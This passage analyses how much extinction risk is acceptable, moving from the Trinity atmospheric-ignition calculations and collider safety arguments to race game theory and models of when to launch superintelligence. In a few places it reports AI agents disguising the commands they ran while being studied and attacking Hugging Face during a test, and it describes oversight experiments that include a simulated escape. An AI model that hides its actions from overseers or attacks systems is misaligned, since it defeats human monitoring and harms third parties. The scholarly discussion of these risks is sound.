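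## Whether any added risk is acceptable: the first atomic test and the argument from repeated risks

In 1942, a group of about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, was working out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the explosion started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, the whole atmosphere might burn. No earlier weapon could have done this, so if it was possible, it was a new route to extinction.

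Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was in the group and later led the bomb project's theoretical division. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough by the idea to report it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe looked at the numbers and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". At Los Alamos, Teller then had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in detail.

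### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, Trinity. The calculations from before the test were probably similar. The report compares two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while radiation removes it, because the nuclei pass their heat to electrons, the electrons radiate it, and most of the radiation escapes through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if:

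energy released by fusion > energy lost to radiation

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that each reaction released a large amount of energy, that nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed, and that all the released energy stayed in the hot region. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

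The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, which they found disquieting. But they calculated that only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to the dangerous temperatures. In such a large fireball, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that this would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

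They were less confident at the end of the report. They could not exclude a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe was also cautious after the war, telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. By the 1970s he was calling it "simply impossible". Physicists at the Livermore laboratory later calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

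### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck. According to Buck, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

The evidence for this limit is poor. Buck was reporting a conversation about events more than a decade earlier. Bethe said that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The 1946 report compares energies but gives no probability, and nothing in it would produce a figure like three in a million. Later writers also disagree on the number. Horgan gives one in three million, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give three in 100,000, about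 ninety times as much, and call the story apocryphal.

The limit is still worth considering as a standard. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone who would have been born later. That is a large number for one test, but a 10% chance of extinction is more than 30,000 times as high as the limit.

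A limit this low is also very hard to meet with a calculation alone, because the calculation might be wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake, and one chance in a hundred that such a mistake hides a real danger. That gives a risk of ten in a million, over three times the limit, however small the calculated risk. To get below the limit, physicists would need a second, independent argument.

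### Experiments that nature had already run

Particle physicists found such an argument when people feared that colliders might destroy the Earth. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people worried that the collisions might create black holes, collapse the vacuum of space, or produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of particles called strange quarks.

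*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* lists the steps needed for a strangelet disaster. Stable strange matter would have to exist, and some of it would have to carry a negative charge, so that it attracted ordinary nuclei. The collider would have to produce some of this negatively charged matter, which would then have to survive slowing down in the surrounding matter, absorb nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Every step is necessary, as with the inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree, and physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Brookhaven commissioned, concluded that established physical laws "firmly excluded" all the proposed disasters.

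In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to rely on evidence from cosmic rays instead of theory. These fast particles from space have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, some of the objects the particles hit should have been destroyed by now.

The same argument later supported the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The Sun, a larger target, has received the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars together about 10³¹.

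However, natural collisions differ somewhat from those in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris moves fast, so a strangelet might break up before doing any harm, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore also considered strangelets that would form in space and later destroy stars, and found that astronomers see far too few exploding stars for such strangelets to be a serious danger. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out possible flaws in these estimates but did not challenge the theoretical arguments for safety. The stars are also better evidence than the Earth's survival, because people would still be alive to see a distant star explode.

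The safety argument for particle colliders was, in effect, that they opened no new route to extinction. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are also existing routes, and that doesn't make them safe. A long history makes an experiment look safe only if nature has repeated it a huge number of times without a disaster.

### Why nobody can do the same for AI

AI safety researchers have neither kind of argument. There is no natural record of superintelligent systems to examine, and nobody has found a quantity like the energy balance that would guarantee everyone's safety as long as it stayed on one side of a line. Konopinski and his colleagues could exaggerate every danger and still get a reassuring answer. If AI researchers make the most cautious assumptions, that a superintelligent system has harmful aims and can get past every safeguard, they have nothing left to calculate. Unlike nitrogen,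 an AI system may also behave differently when someone is studying it, as OpenAI's agents showed when they disguised the commands they were running.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2025 that AI companies should estimate what he calls the *Compton constant*, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." His own estimate was 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a standard method, the results would create political pressure for safety rules.

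Tegmark, Engels and their colleagues also took a first step towards such a method. They had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. From the results, they estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead on a rating scale like the one used in chess. The estimates ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape from a company to 51.7% in the debate, where a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. But the games were simple, and the models misbehaved because the researchers had instructed them to. Nobody knows how to turn these estimates into the chance of losing control of a real system, so any Compton constant a company published today would be based mostly on opinion.

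Such a figure might still be useful, because others could challenge its assumptions and compare it with the risks society accepts elsewhere. Engels and colleagues note that American safety standards require fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Regulators can set such limits because engineers have long records of how aircraft and reactors fail.

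The Compton constant would also need a factor for the chance that losing control leads to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment. He added that "most people could die" in that case, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

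### If people accept one risk, will they accept the next?

Suppose a company did calculate a 10% risk of extinction. *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for refusing it whatever the benefits. Someone willing to hear reasons for risking extinction will sometimes find them convincing, and there will be new reasons in the future. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because the same person can be persuaded to postpone stopping again. Each accepted gamble adds to the total risk until extinction is almost certain. The paper concludes that people have to draw the line now, and compares the alternative to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 80 million.

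If twenty extinction risks are independent and each is 10%, the chance of surviving them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With fifty such risks, it is about 0.5%.

This result depends on the risks staying the same size. If the first risk is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which never falls below about 81%. The table compares several patterns, using invented numbers except for the limit attributed to Compton.

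| Size of each risk | Survival after 20 risks | After 100 risks | If they never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 69% | 59% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Always three in a million | 99.994% | 99.97% | 0% |

The risks have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, as it does in the third row but not in the second. The last row shows that someone who took only risks as small as Compton's supposed limit could take over 200,000 of them before the chance of survival fell to a half. The post mentions the first atomic test and the first particle accelerators as gambles of the same kind as AI. If the physicists were right, those gambles added almost nothing to the total risk, and accepting them was no reason to accept a 10% risk.

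One could therefore accept some risk without accepting endless risk, for example by limiting the combined risk from all such gambles to 1% and refusing any that would push the total higher. The post's author could reply that people would find reasons to raise the limit. That might well be true, but it is a prediction about how people behave, and it also applies to a complete ban, since a generation that refuses all extinction risks can't stop the next one from changing the rule.

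The arithmetic also assumes that the risks are independent, but repeated gambles of the same kind often are not. Before Trinity, scientists were uncertain whether an atomic explosion could ignite air at all. If it could not, the thousandth explosion of that size was as safe as the first. Suppose someone had believed there was a 10% chance that every such explosion would ignite the atmosphere and a 90% chance that none would. The risk from twenty tests would have been 10% in total, rather than the 88% for independent risks, and all of it would have come with the first test.

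AI developers can learn from past systems too, but less reliably. An alignment method that works on one system might fail on a more capable one. Results from one bomb test might also not have applied to a larger bomb, but physicists could calculate how the energy balance changed with size.

### A risk that ends the series

A commenter on the post questioned whether building AI is just one more gamble among many. If it succeeded, the commenter suggested, it might bring "robust safety" and end the gambles with extinction. Humanity would then face a 10% risk once and have a 90% chance of surviving. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the risks humanity would otherwise face. Models of when to build superintelligence can be used to study this question.

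This is a good reply to the claim that accepting one risk means accepting an endless series, because the reason for accepting this one could not apply again. But it sets a very high standard for success. An AI system that obeys its makers and cures diseases would not end the series if other companies could still build dangerous ones, or if its own makers replaced it every few months. To end the series, the system would have to leave the world able to prevent further risks of this kind, either through a government that could enforce a ban or through the system itself. Some people would consider the power needed to do that a danger in itself.

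The reply is also easy to misuse. A company could call each of its models the last dangerous step before safety, which, by the post's argument, would be another way of moving the line. One way to test such a claim would be to ask, before the company builds the model, what exactly would prevent the next gamble.

The Trinity test shows how success can end one risk and create another. The atmosphere did not ignite, but the test opened the way to nuclear arsenals and a danger of nuclear war that has lasted more than eighty years. Anyone who had considered only the risk of ignition would have missed by far the larger part of the danger.

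### The post's own exceptions

The post allows two exceptions. One is that AI might reduce other extinction risks by more than it adds, for instance by helping nuclear powers disarm. AI would then lower the total risk, and refusing it would be the riskier choice. The author doubts that the benefits are large enough but thinks the possibility is worth investigating.

This exception replaces a simple refusal to risk extinction with a comparison of two total risks, which is much harder to make and leaves room for the kind of persuasion the author wanted to rule out. But the author was right to include it, because a rule against any new risk would forbid a vaccine with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, even if it prevented a much larger one.

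The other exception is for a fate worse than extinction. The post's example is the fear, common in American AI companies, that China will use AI to impose a permanent tyranny on the world. Compton made the opposite judgement about the tyranny he feared, telling Buck, by her account, that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Compton's view seems more plausible for most tyrannies, since people can survive a dictatorship and later overthrow it. An AI-run tyranny might be much harder to overthrow, so that exception can't be dismissed. But to rely on it, a company would have to show that such a tyranny is likely without its system, that its system makes it less likely, and that this reduction is worth the added chance of extinction. Powerful AI might also create a tyranny at home. Rendall and two colleagues judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple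 Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### What one company adds

Most decisions about AI are made by people who control only one company or one country. Suppose that five companies are close to building equally dangerous systems, and that the first to finish will create a 10% risk of extinction. If one company drops out, another will still finish first and the risk will still be 10%. Each company therefore adds no risk compared with what would happen without it, even though the risk would fall to zero if all five dropped out.

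In the earlier example of a nuclear war that ends in an engineered virus, the contributions added up to more than the total risk. Here they add up to less, because any one company is enough to create the whole risk. Each of the five can truthfully say that it makes no difference to the risk, even though together they create all of it.

A company can also be wrong about its rivals. Nautilus describes how Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead because German scientists were probably working on a bomb for Hitler. But according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on the bomb by 1942. If Germany had been about to test one, the American test would have added little to the risk of igniting the atmosphere. As it was, nobody else would have tested a bomb for some years, so the American test added whatever risk of ignition there was.

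Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. This kind of belief can become self-fulfilling, because each new company gives the others more reason to think stopping would be pointless.

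A company might also claim that its participation reduces the risk because it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose its staying in the race lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. If it left, the risk would return to 10% unless its departure persuaded everyone else to stop. Leaving would then be safer only if it had more than a 10% chance of persuading them. A quiet departure seems unlikely to have that much chance, but one made as part of an agreement might.

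### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why rational competitors might build something they expect to do more harm than good. In the model, two players race to deploy AGI. The winner gets nearly all the benefits, but a disaster harms both equally, no matter who caused it.

A simpler game with invented numbers shows the main idea. The first company to deploy has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins a prize worth 100. The other company gets nothing, and if neither deploys, both get nothing. Each company is certain that its rival will deploy if it doesn't.

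| Cost of a disaster to each company | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result of letting the rival deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90 − 200 = −110 | −200 |
| 20,000 | 90 − 2,000 = −1,910 | −2,000 |

Both companies expect to lose, and both would be better off if neither deployed. But deploying first is always 90 points better than waiting, even if the disaster is ten times as bad, because the expected loss from the disaster appears in both columns and cancels out.

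Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, because a player without a rival would need a larger expected prize to justify the larger risk, while players in a race still deploy at the same point. Telling competitors that AI is more dangerous than they thought would therefore not slow them down.

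The result depends on both systems being equally dangerous. Suppose one company's system has a 15% chance of causing the smaller disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance. If the more dangerous company deploys first, its expected result is 85 − 300, or −215, which is worse than the −200 it expects if it lets its rival win. A company that cares about survival should therefore let a safer rival deploy first, if it can admit that the rival is safer.

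The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Donald Trump seems to agree, having said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues report several doubts about this assumption. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spying to erode any lead. The players have less reason to rush if coming second is tolerable. But they act on what they believe, so they could race just as hard if they overestimate the prize.

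The most important assumption is that the rival will certainly go ahead. Tan contrasts this model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published in 2025, in which players decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected disaster is worse than losing the advantage of being first. The simple game shows how the two results fit together. If there is a probability h that the rival will also hold back, waiting is better than deploying when:

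h × (expected cost of the disaster) > 90

With the smaller disaster, the expected loss is 200, so a company should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 45% likely to wait too. With the larger disaster, that threshold falls to 4.5%. The size of the disaster matters a great deal to the decision unless there is no chance that the rival will wait.

Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. One is to make the company that deploys an unsafe system legally liable for the harm to everyone. The other is to share the prize, so that being first matters less. The weakness of liability is that nobody can sue after extinction. Tan replies that a company can't know whether its system would cause a total disaster or a smaller one, so the threat of paying for the smaller one should still make it more careful. This argument is reasonable for a company that fears bankruptcy, but liability would do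 little to restrain a government. Sharing the prize doesn't have this problem, though it needs an agreement that the winner can't later ignore.

The model also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack only partly fits that prediction, because the company delayed some work but still released Astra less than two months later.

### Stopping together

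Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should improve AI safety, on its own and in cooperation with others, and avoid provoking a race. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

In their estimates, the baseline depends heavily on who stops. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A halt would remove the risk from the baseline only if it covered everyone.

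The proposed agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track specialised AI chips, and any group of more than 16 top-end chips would have to be in a monitored building. Because better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power, the agreement would also restrict some research.

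Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would delay useful AI, cause the United States to lose its lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

Inspections would help each side believe that the other was holding back, which raises h in the simple game. When the possible disaster is extinction, h may not have to be very high for holding back to make sense, so cooperation is less hopeless than it looks to a company that considers only its own decision. But inspections have to work before the race is nearly over, because a country that thinks it is a few months from winning has much less reason to let inspectors in.

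## When to build superintelligence: one large risk against many accumulating ones

A decades-long halt to AI development would also postpone any protection superintelligence could give against other dangers. Several writers therefore ask when to build superintelligence, as well as whether to build it. Waiting adds to the state risks but may reduce the transition risk from AI.

### What superintelligence might protect against

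Stephen McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a danger and would be powerful enough to remove all the others. Drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), he says it could invent defences against natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, or help people settle other planets so that civilisation would survive the loss of the Earth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom adds that it could warn governments about the consequences of their decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

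It is harder to protect people from each other than from asteroids. An AI system can give excellent advice about avoiding a war, but leaders can ignore it. If almost anyone could make a deadly pathogen, preventing disaster might require monitoring everyone, or much better cooperation between countries than exists now. Even asteroid defence could be misused, because people who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it.

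Harris (2023), in *Summary*, outlines a paper on existential risk by the philosopher David Thorstad. Readers of the outline disagreed about how completely AI would protect humanity. One expected aligned AI to reduce other existential risks permanently. Another called it wishful thinking to expect nearly all risk to disappear forever. A third asked what could keep posing a 10% risk to humanity every century, arguing that a civilisation that had already discovered almost every technology could build defences against all known threats without worrying about new ones. The danger would have to be one with no defence, or one whose defence nobody could afford, and this reader thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that such a danger exists.

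That is a good argument about the distant future, but humanity would have to survive until then. Another reader pointed out that AI itself might remain a danger in every century, as long as people were less capable than the systems they were trying to control.

A superintelligence might also become dangerous before it can protect us. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks experience and other people's trust. He thinks it might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Negotiating disarmament is presumably one of the jobs that would take longer. A misaligned system might need much less time to do serious harm.

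### What a year's delay costs

McAleese bases his comparison on the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*. They are estimates of existential catastrophe, not of extinction alone.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for this century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
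| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

McAleese treats the last five rows as state risks. Together they come to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003 percentage points a year. He estimates that a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, some 300 times the yearly risk from those five. If these five were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years for safe AI and accumulate only about a 3% risk from them.

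The estimate of one percentage point a year is a guess. McAleese starts from a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have caused an existential catastrophe. He chose 50% because it lies between Ord's 10%, which assumes a great deal of future safety work, and the 90% or more that he thinks plausible with no such work. He then assumes that research would progress steadily and reduce the risk almost to zero in about 50 years. The easiest problems will probably run out, which would slow the research, but more people will probably join the field, and their experiments will become more relevant as AI gets closer to superintelligence. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

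He defends such rough figures by pointing out that existential risks differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The defense works well for the state risks, because even if safety research achieved only a tenth of what he supposes, a year's delay would still remove about 30 times as much risk as it added.

The case for building superintelligence quickly depends on the risks from other new technologies. Engineered pandemics and the two risks below them in the table add up to about 8%, nearly as much as the risk from AI. If superintelligence comes first and removes these dangers, humanity faces only the 10% risk from AI. If it comes last, humanity faces all of the risks, and the total is 1 − 0.916 × 0.9, or about 17.6%.

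However, building AI sooner also leaves less time to make it safe. If each lost year added one percentage point of risk, building AI eight years sooner would raise its own risk from 10% to 18% and cancel the benefit. McAleese recognises this problem and concludes that building AI sooner would help only if the other technologies are more dangerous than AI or becoming more so.

That conclusion is too favourable to speed, because a delay adds only the part of the 8% risk that falls within it. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% amounts to about 0.09 points a year, less than a tenth of the reduction in AI risk that McAleese expects from a year of safety research. Rushing makes sense only if most of the danger from other technologies falls in the next few years, or if safety research is much slower than he thinks. If a year of research removed only 0.1 points of AI risk, about a tenth of what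 he expects, it would barely make up for the danger of waiting.

We also can't use Ord's figures to estimate how dangerous a century without superintelligence would be, because they describe the century he expects, in which AI may well arrive and might either help terrorists or stop them. Ord himself does not favour hurrying. He told Wiblin he would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause implies that development will restart automatically, whereas a moratorium would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it.

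McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, and speeding up protective ones. This would avoid the trade-off, but it needs a lot of cooperation, which a war between great powers could make impossible. Slowing AI could also backfire if computer chips kept improving. By the time development resumed, many small groups might be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including groups with no money for safety.

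### The most AI risk worth taking

A simple model shows how long to wait if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Bostrom credits it to Binder (2021). It assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all other extinction risks and that a misaligned one would kill everyone. Let b be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Let x be the risk from launching AI, which starts at x₀ and falls at a rate k as research makes it safer. If people launch after t years, then:

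P(survival) = e^(−bt) × (1 − x), where x = x₀e^(−kt)

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk by k times x. It costs b times (1 − x), because an extinction during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

kx = b(1 − x), so x = b / (b + k)

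Suppose the risk from other causes, b, is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk falls at a rate, k, of 10% a year. The best time to launch is then when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. At a launch risk of 5%, waiting another year removes about 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds less than 0.1 points of other risk, so it is better to wait. At 0.5%, another year removes only 0.05 points and adds 0.1, so the best time to launch has already passed. If the launch risk starts at 10%, it takes about 23 years to fall to 1%.

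Faster safety research lowers the acceptable risk of building superintelligence, because a short wait reduces the danger by more. If research stops making progress, there is no reason to wait any longer, however dangerous the system still is. If the other dangers never end, any chance of escaping them is better than none, which reverses the argument from repeated risks.

That conclusion may apply only after a very long time, so it is less reckless than it sounds. A civilisation that faces a 0.1% yearly risk can expect to last a thousand years, and in that time it might find another way to reduce the risk. The model leaves out this possibility by keeping b constant.

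### Leaders who fear for themselves

The model also implies that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk from AI. A government that fears an attack might put its yearly chance of being destroyed at 1%, even if the attack would leave most of humanity alive. With b at 1% and k at 10%, it would launch superintelligence at a risk of about 9%, nine times the limit for humanity as a whole. Everyone would bear that risk, including people in countries the government had not consulted.

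This may help explain why countries are hurrying. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating, although standard investment theory predicts delay when the outcome is extremely uncertain. A government that would regard defeat by its rival as a catastrophe has a high b, and it raises the other government's b by racing.

In such a world, publishing a new safety method could conceivably do harm. Suppose the launch risk is 12%, and the method cuts it to 8%. The frightened government would now launch immediately, at eight times the risk that is best for humanity. In the model this is an improvement, because the government would otherwise have launched a few years later at 9%. But the method could make things worse if the government would have lost power or signed an agreement during those years.

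### When AI leaves some danger behind

So far, a successful launch has removed every other danger. That assumption is easy to relax, although the following step is not part of Binder's model. Suppose that after a successful launch humanity still faces a yearly extinction risk c. Because that risk never ends, we now have to ask about survival over a fixed period of T years:

P(survival) = e^(−bt) × (1 − x) × e^(−c(T − t))

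Waiting a year now exposes people to b instead of c, so it costs only the difference between them. The best launch risk becomes:

x = (b − c) / (b − c + k)

With b at 0.1% and k at 10%, the limit is 1% if AI removes all other danger, about 0.5% if it removes half, and about 0.1% if it removes a tenth. If c equals b, AI gives no protection and the limit is zero. If c is larger than b, because AI makes wars or pandemics more likely, even a perfectly aligned system reduces humanity's chance of surviving the period, so no launch risk is worth taking for the sake of survival.

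In the earlier example, protective AI cut the other risks from 3.2% to 1.2% a century, so building it was better than never building it if the takeover risk was below about 2%. If people can build it later and k is 10%, launching now is better than waiting only if the takeover risk is below about 0.2%. A system with a 1% takeover risk would therefore be better than no AI, but launching it this year would be a mistake.

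### How dangerous is the wait?

The limit depends heavily on the yearly risk from other causes, and people disagree greatly about how large that risk is. The table uses the original model, in which AI removes all other risk.

| Basis for the background risk | Risk per year | Limit if AI risk falls by 10% a year | Limit if AI risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Ord's risks except AI, spread evenly | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |
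| Ord's state risks only | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, named causes except AI | 0.0012% | 0.012% | 0.12% |
| Comparison with other mammals | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

The superforecasters' row is the sum of their median forecasts for nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes by 2100. Unlike Ord's figures, it covers only extinction, which is one reason it is so much lower.

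The last row comes from someone's guess in an online debate about AI. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a one in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. Humans live almost everywhere and are unusually resilient, so the person guessed that our chance is a hundred times lower. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger from climate shifts or competing species, but it is little help in estimating the danger from engineered diseases, because no other mammal has been able to make one.

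People who accept the lowest rates of background risk have almost no reason to take a risk with AI to protect humanity. They still don't have to wait forever, because if AI risk falls by 10% a year, each tenfold cut in the background risk adds only about 23 years to the best waiting time. But this assumes research continues at the same pace until the danger is down to one in ten million, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that figure.

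The rate of safety progress matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. With Ord's figures, someone should refuse a 5% risk if they expect AI risk to fall by 10% a year, but accept it if they expect a fall of 1% a year. People who agree about every danger in the table could therefore still disagree about whether to launch because they expect different rates of progress.

### Risky surgery for people alive today

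In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if they want those alive today to live as long and as well as possible. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will die eventually unless medicine changes radically.

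He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age, the chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. If it never rose, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, therefore increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made those years twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

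Launching now and never launching are not the only options, so Bostrom also models delay. In this model, people die at a yearly rate of 2.5% while they wait, and the risk from AI falls as research continues. The best delay is usually short. If the initial risk is low, it is best to launch at once unless safety research is extremely fast. If the initial risk is higher, the best delay is typically less than ten years. The longest delays occur when research moves at an intermediate speed, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it pointless.

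The table compares the best delay for his aim with the best delay for human survival. Both calculations assume that the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. The first uses his formula, and the second uses Binder's model with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| | Longest average life for people alive today | Best chance of human survival |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after | 9 years | 64 years |
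| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 32% | 1.9% |
| Chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch | 68% | 92% |
| Chance that a person alive today is still alive at the launch | 80% | 20% |
| Average remaining life of people alive today | 774 years | 312 years |

The two aims conflict because only one of them counts ordinary deaths. In Bostrom's model, a person who dies of cancer during the wait loses the chance of a 1,400-year life, which is a huge loss, but the death doesn't affect whether humanity survives. The early launch is much better for the average person alive today, but it makes extinction several times as likely. Bostrom's results therefore don't show that AI lowers the risk of extinction, and he doesn't claim that they do. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. His 2003 paper showed that, if those interests count equally, even a very long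 delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

Bostrom argues that people who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer to launch superintelligence, because most of the extra centuries count for little to them. So should people who would not risk the life they have for a chance of a much longer one. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, caring less about the distant future can become a reason to launch sooner. The old and the ill should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

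Medical progress without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, a 50-year wait for safer AI would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

A more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then study the real system, slowly increase its abilities and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, until the easy improvements run out. In many versions of the model, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it fully.

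This advice depends on being able to stop at the right moment. A company can wait only as long as its lead over its rivals lasts, and Bostrom thinks the current leads are a few months at most. A system may also be dangerous before its makers launch it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, a stage that carries no risk in the model.

Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which nobody knows how dangerous the new system is and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 95% chance of killing everyone would almost always fail. But a system with a 20% risk would pass four tests in five, and one with a 10% risk would pass nine in ten, so a few tests could hardly distinguish them. The tests are still useful because they allow an early launch after repeated passes and a longer delay after failures, provided the people in charge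 are willing to act on a failure.

He lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and leave people less willing to pause when it mattered. It might drive research into secret military programmes, or require enforcement strict enough to lead towards a worldwide dictatorship. It might also become permanent, in which case everyone alive would, in his model, die of something else. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but most don't apply to every kind of pause. For example, a company that is ahead can pause until its competitors catch up, without inspectors to enforce it.

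### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and considers mainly their well-being, leaving out most of what they want. Many people care about what happens after their death. Häggström expects that an average person, if asked how great a risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would be appalled by the question and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

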